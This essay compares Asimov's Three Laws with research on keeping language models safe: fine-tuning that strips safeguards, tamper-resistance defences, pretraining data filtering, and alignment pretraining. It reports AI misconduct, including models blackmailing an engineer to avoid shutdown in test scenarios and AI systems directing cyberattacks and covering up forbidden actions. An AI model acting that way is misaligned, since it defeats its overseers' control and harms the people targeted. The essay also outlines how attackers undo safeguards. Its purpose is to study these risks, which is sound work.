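Rosati and colleagues distinguish two uses for their results. In what they call the safety regime, the aim is to keep people from removing safeguards by mistake. In the security regime, the aim is to stop someone who is trying to remove them. The researchers think controlling the speed of training is useful for the first but that it can't provide guarantees for the second. Qi and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between the average user and the worst attacker.

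The distinction is a good one, and accidents like those with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are worth preventing. Someone who weakens a model's refusals by mistake won't repeat the training with different random seeds or study the theory of curvature to get around a defence, so a defence that is useless against a determined opponent can still protect this person.

Some evidence suggests that models can be built to resist losing their safeguards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary and a protected version of Llama 2 on 2,000 harmless prompts that sounded sensitive. The ordinary version's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 100% to 90%, while the protected version's fell only to 98%. But a defence designed against attackers doesn't necessarily prevent accidental damage to safeguards. Qi and colleagues tested another defence, RepNoise, and found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples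 restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

SpecDef's inventors recommend it for the safety regime, but it is an odd fit because it prevents accidental loss of safeguards by preventing fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes the model to write discharge letters will at least know that something is wrong when the output turns to gibberish, but it would probably then find another model that it could train. Until someone makes a version that allows harmless fine-tuning, SpecDef suits developers who want people to run their model exactly as published.

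For the security regime, Rosati and colleagues say that even a high training cost would deter only opponents with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons. That may still overstate the protection. If one person in a thousand can defeat an open-weight model's defences, that person can upload the altered copy, and the other 999 can download it without any skill. A safe that one burglar in a thousand can open is still worth having, because it protects its contents from the other 999.

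## Safeguards put in during pretraining

SpecDef and the other defences against tampering are all applied to a model that already works. The laws are among the assumptions of Gerrigel's standard theory, so a roboticist who uses it never starts with a lawless brain. A language model's developer can come closest to this by acting during pretraining, while the model is still acquiring its abilities. The developer can leave a dangerous subject out of the training text, or add text about how an AI should behave.

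### Leaving out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the biology most relevant to weapons. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics that are close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

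Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words on a list, which another language model drew up from 24,453 documents about the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these words goes straight into the training text. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be about the unwanted subject. The developers drop those that score above a threshold.

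Looking up words takes little computation, and the second stage reads only about 8% of the documents, so the filter used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training a model. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to lose harmless documents rather than keep dangerous ones, so they dropped everything the word list had flagged from the first 500 billion tokens of training text. For one version of the model, they used the second stage to restore nearly half of the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens.

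A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second, harder test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test and matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

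The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas protections added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues did not run TAR alongside their own models, because it takes a lot of computation and had proved unreliable in earlier tests. They did compare filtering with circuit breaking, another method that disrupts a finished model's handling of a subject, and found that filtering resisted this training for more than ten times as long.

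The difference was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the blocked biology. The hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its discharge letters could use a filtered one, whereas SpecDef would prevent the fine-tuning.

### What it costs to teach the subject back

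O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot in absolute terms. Their longest attempts took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost.

They think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good training text. WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless. Truly dangerous text might be harder to assemble, because only experts could write or select it. But it is not known how much of it an attacker would need, and anyone who collected it could share it.

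Filtering may work better when combined with other measures during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their model with one billion weights needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone. The added steps also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text they wanted to keep, although this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

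There is some evidence that filtering works better in larger models too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. But all the models in these studies are small. Those in *Deep Ignorance* trained only until they could answer half of the questions in WMDP-Bio, and nobody had turned them into chatbots.

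### Missing knowledge is not a rule of conduct

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data follows Kletz's method of removing a hazard instead of controlling it, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. The robot bird in "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" is similarly safe without the Three Laws because its brain can do little beyond its one narrow task.

Unlike the bird, a language model can acquire dangerous abilities by reading. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers with the help of another model, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's abstract along with the question. In *The Naked Sun*, the robots that served the poisoned milk had the First Law but didn't know what was in the glass. A filtered model has the opposite problem, because once somebody supplies the biology it lacks, it has no rule against helping.

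O'Brien and colleagues point out that this matters less when the user could have read the same paper. It matters more if the model can combine or apply what it reads better than the user can. Circuit breaking made the models bad at using the supplied abstracts, so the two methods worked well together. No combination the researchers tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with information.

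They also tried teaching the model false biology, not just withholding the facts. They had Claude add errors to the documents behind the filter's word list, and mixed the rewritten versions into the last stage of training. This gave no clear advantage over filtering, and the filtered models often scored higher on the questions after training on the false text. They suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

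A company also has to decide what counts as dangerous, and much biology is useful to both doctors and poisoners. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company that keeps its weights private could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, study how to confine such knowledge to parts of a model that can be switched on or off. This is the opposite of inseparability, because the company makes the dangerous part easy to remove so that the rest is safe without it.

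Filtering works much better against some dangers than others. Two other research groups removed rude and hateful text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these projects and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

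They suggest this is because knowledge differs from **propensities**, the ways a model tends to behave. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of them. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, and it may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results. It implies that filtering could not produce anything like the First Law, because a ban on harming people is a propensity. Removing every example of harm from the training text would mean removing most of history and literature, and a model trained on the rest might not recognise harm.

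### Adding text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to instil a rule of conduct in language models by using stories and articles about AI systems. The plot that Asimov was sick of, in which a robot destroys its maker, is still common, and language models are trained on a great deal of it. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model that learns from such text how AIs behave will behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant.

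They wrote 4,174 questions, using Claude and a collection of writing on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers and users want. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned choice usually has an obvious attraction for the AI, such as more power or avoiding shutdown.

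Other language models then wrote almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, as news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. Half of the collection shows AIs choosing well in situations like those in the questions and explains why they rejected the alternative, while the other half shows them choosing badly. Tice and colleagues compared four models of 6.9 billion weights. In two of them, one kind of document made up about 1% of the training text.

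The researchers generated matching documents for the questions drawn from articles and podcasts. They generated none for the questions drawn from a textbook, to test whether the models would apply what they had learned to those too. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for the same models after identical post-training, when the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

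| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random choice would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model, at 45%, had hardly any preference between the two actions. Training on the added documents gave it a strong preference. The results on the textbook questions suggest that it learned more than the right answers to particular questions, although a single model wrote both sets of questions and they cover similar subjects.

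Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action before rejecting it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the right response. The model trained on filtered text had read very little about such situations.

The result for post-training is harder to interpret. Tice and colleagues used about 2.15 million conversations, followed by roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The safety examples among them mostly concerned rude language and requests for dangerous help, and had little to do with seeking power or deceiving developers. Post-training therefore didn't train strongly on the behavior the questions measure, which made it a weak test of whether the effects of pretraining last. A conventional model of about the same size, OLMo 2, scored 8% with the same instruction, so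 alignment pretraining isn't the only way to get a low score.

The strangest result came from the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs, which chose misaligned actions less often after post-training than the ordinary model did. This may be because a model that has clearly learned what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it, which would fit the result with the rude text.

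Alignment pretraining modestly reduced ability. Over seven tests, the ordinary model averaged 49% after post-training, and the one given good examples throughout averaged 45%. On one set of school science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### How early the lesson has to come

The researchers also tried adding the documents about well-behaved AIs late in training. They trained an ordinary pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from such documents. These tokens made up the last 1% or less of its training before post-training. When instructed to be harmless, it scored 9%, the same as the model trained on such documents throughout. Without the instruction, the two scored 15% and 13%.

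This helps developers, who can add the documents to a model they already have. But it makes the method less like Gerrigel's theory, because if the laws can be added in the last 1% of the work, the developer already had a working model without them. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs late in training also had an effect. A model trained on them at the end still made misaligned choices 43% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

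Alignment pretraining is therefore closer to an early and unusually broad form of post-training than to the laws in a positronic brain. Its effects might still last better than those of ordinary post-training. One reason to expect them to last comes from a theory about what happens to a model's earlier lessons when later training disturbs them.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when someone fine-tunes it further. They call this **elasticity**, and compare the model to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

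In the comparison, each spring is a set of training data, and a larger set makes a stiffer spring. The stretch is how far the model's predictions move away from that data when new training disturbs it. Ignoring constants, their result is

*size of pretraining data × shift away from it = size of post-training data × shift away from it*

Tice and colleagues trained their models on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and about 4 billion tokens of conversations in post-training. Because the pretraining data was nearly 140 times as large, a small disturbance should move a model about 140 times as far from its post-training as from its pretraining.

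Ji and colleagues derive this by treating the model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, by giving short codes to likely words. A model with limited capacity compresses best overall by favouring the larger collection. The proof assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape and that the model trains on everything at once. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage may matter more than its size suggests, so the theory needs support from experiments.

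In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Returning to an earlier stage was easier, with lower training error in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny. In the closest comparison, the errors were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training behaved best at first, but they lost that behaviour fastest and ended up worse than the others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to their having moved furthest from their pretrained state, which made the pull back towards it strongest. This is discouraging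 for anyone who hopes to protect a model simply by adding more safety training at the end. The loss was also faster in larger models (the sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining.

Elasticity would help bring back bad habits that a model learned in pretraining, but it could also restore good ones after someone had disturbed them, which is why Tice and colleagues take it as a reason to start early. Filtering is a simpler case, because a filtered model has no knowledge of the subject removed from its training data to return to.

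Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as a remedy but doubt that it is worth the cost. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the filtering itself is cheap. But a company that has already pretrained its model would have to pay to pretrain it again, which Tice and colleagues put at about $35,000 even for one of their small models.

### Whether the added lessons survive fine-tuning

Surviving post-training is a fairly easy test, since post-training also aims at good behaviour. Tice and colleagues ran two harder ones.

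Tice and colleagues first fine-tuned their finished models on about 728 million tokens of harmless material, mostly multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models did not drift back towards their pretrained scores, which they should have done if elasticity were strong. The model with good examples kept its low rate of misaligned choices, and they conclude that alignment pretraining is robust to this kind of training.

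But the other models also changed little, so the test gives no sign that lessons from pretraining last longer than lessons from post-training. It doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, because they trained their models directly against the earlier lesson, while Python exercises have nothing to do with seeking power. It also doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, because Tice and colleagues didn't measure refusals.

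In the second, much harsher test, they fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport, the sort of data that causes emergent misalignment. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining was consistently better than the others. For example, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

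So good pretraining, if it had any pull on the model, did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to villainous characters, which may explain this result, since adding 1% of text about good AIs does not remove those characters from the pretraining data. Even the filtered text had lost only its discussion of AIs and of other wicked non-human minds, and still contained plenty of human villains.

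These experiments did not test what alignment pretraining had taught against an attack as sustained as the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. But fine-tuning on narrow bad advice was enough to overcome it, and an attacker could do at least that much. The evidence for tamper resistance is much stronger for keeping knowledge out of a model during pretraining than for teaching it good behavior.

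### How far trained values carry over

A rule also has to apply in situations that nobody prepared the model for. The First Law covers a robot on Mercury as well as one in a nursery, without separate lessons for each.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case in which safety training failed to carry over from conversations to tasks where Claude acted on its own. In fictional tests in 2025, Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude's safety training up to then had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests had it doing things like reading and sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had no relevant lesson to draw on and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse when the AI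 in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

The assistant was trained on about 10,000 examples of declining to do the wrong thing in situations similar to those in three tests. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%.

Training a model on situations like those in a safety test can improve its score without making it much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after this kind of training, but in situations unlike the training examples it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that trained only on the test would leave the problem nearly unchanged and make it harder to detect.

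A different set of examples worked better. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The examples are quite unlike the tests, because Claude takes no action itself. Even so, 3 million tokens of them were as effective as 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and they also improved the results of a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

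They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, much as Tice and colleagues had done. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through further training with rewards. But that training was meant to make the model less harmful, so this result too is weak evidence that the benefit would survive tampering.

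Documents of this kind may also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned both in the same way. The models could end up with different values. The documents seem to influence which general principle a model learns from an example of what to do in one case.

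Elijah Baley had watched Daneel behave well but still wanted it tested for the First Law, since good behaviour in familiar situations may have another cause. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have settled this question for Claude. They tested a limited set of situations and say they can't rule out others in which Claude would do serious harm. Their models also gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own, which suggests that some of them had learned the constitution partly as facts about Claude rather than about themselves.

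Seven months later, some of the failures were real. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, wants to be able to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they can't fully predict how their methods will work in new settings.

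Gerrigel's quick test of Daneel relied on the First Law affecting everything a robot does. If a trained value affects only some of what a model does, an examiner has to find the situations where that value fails. Reading the model's answers is also becoming less reliable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team has therefore begun monitoring the model's internal activity.
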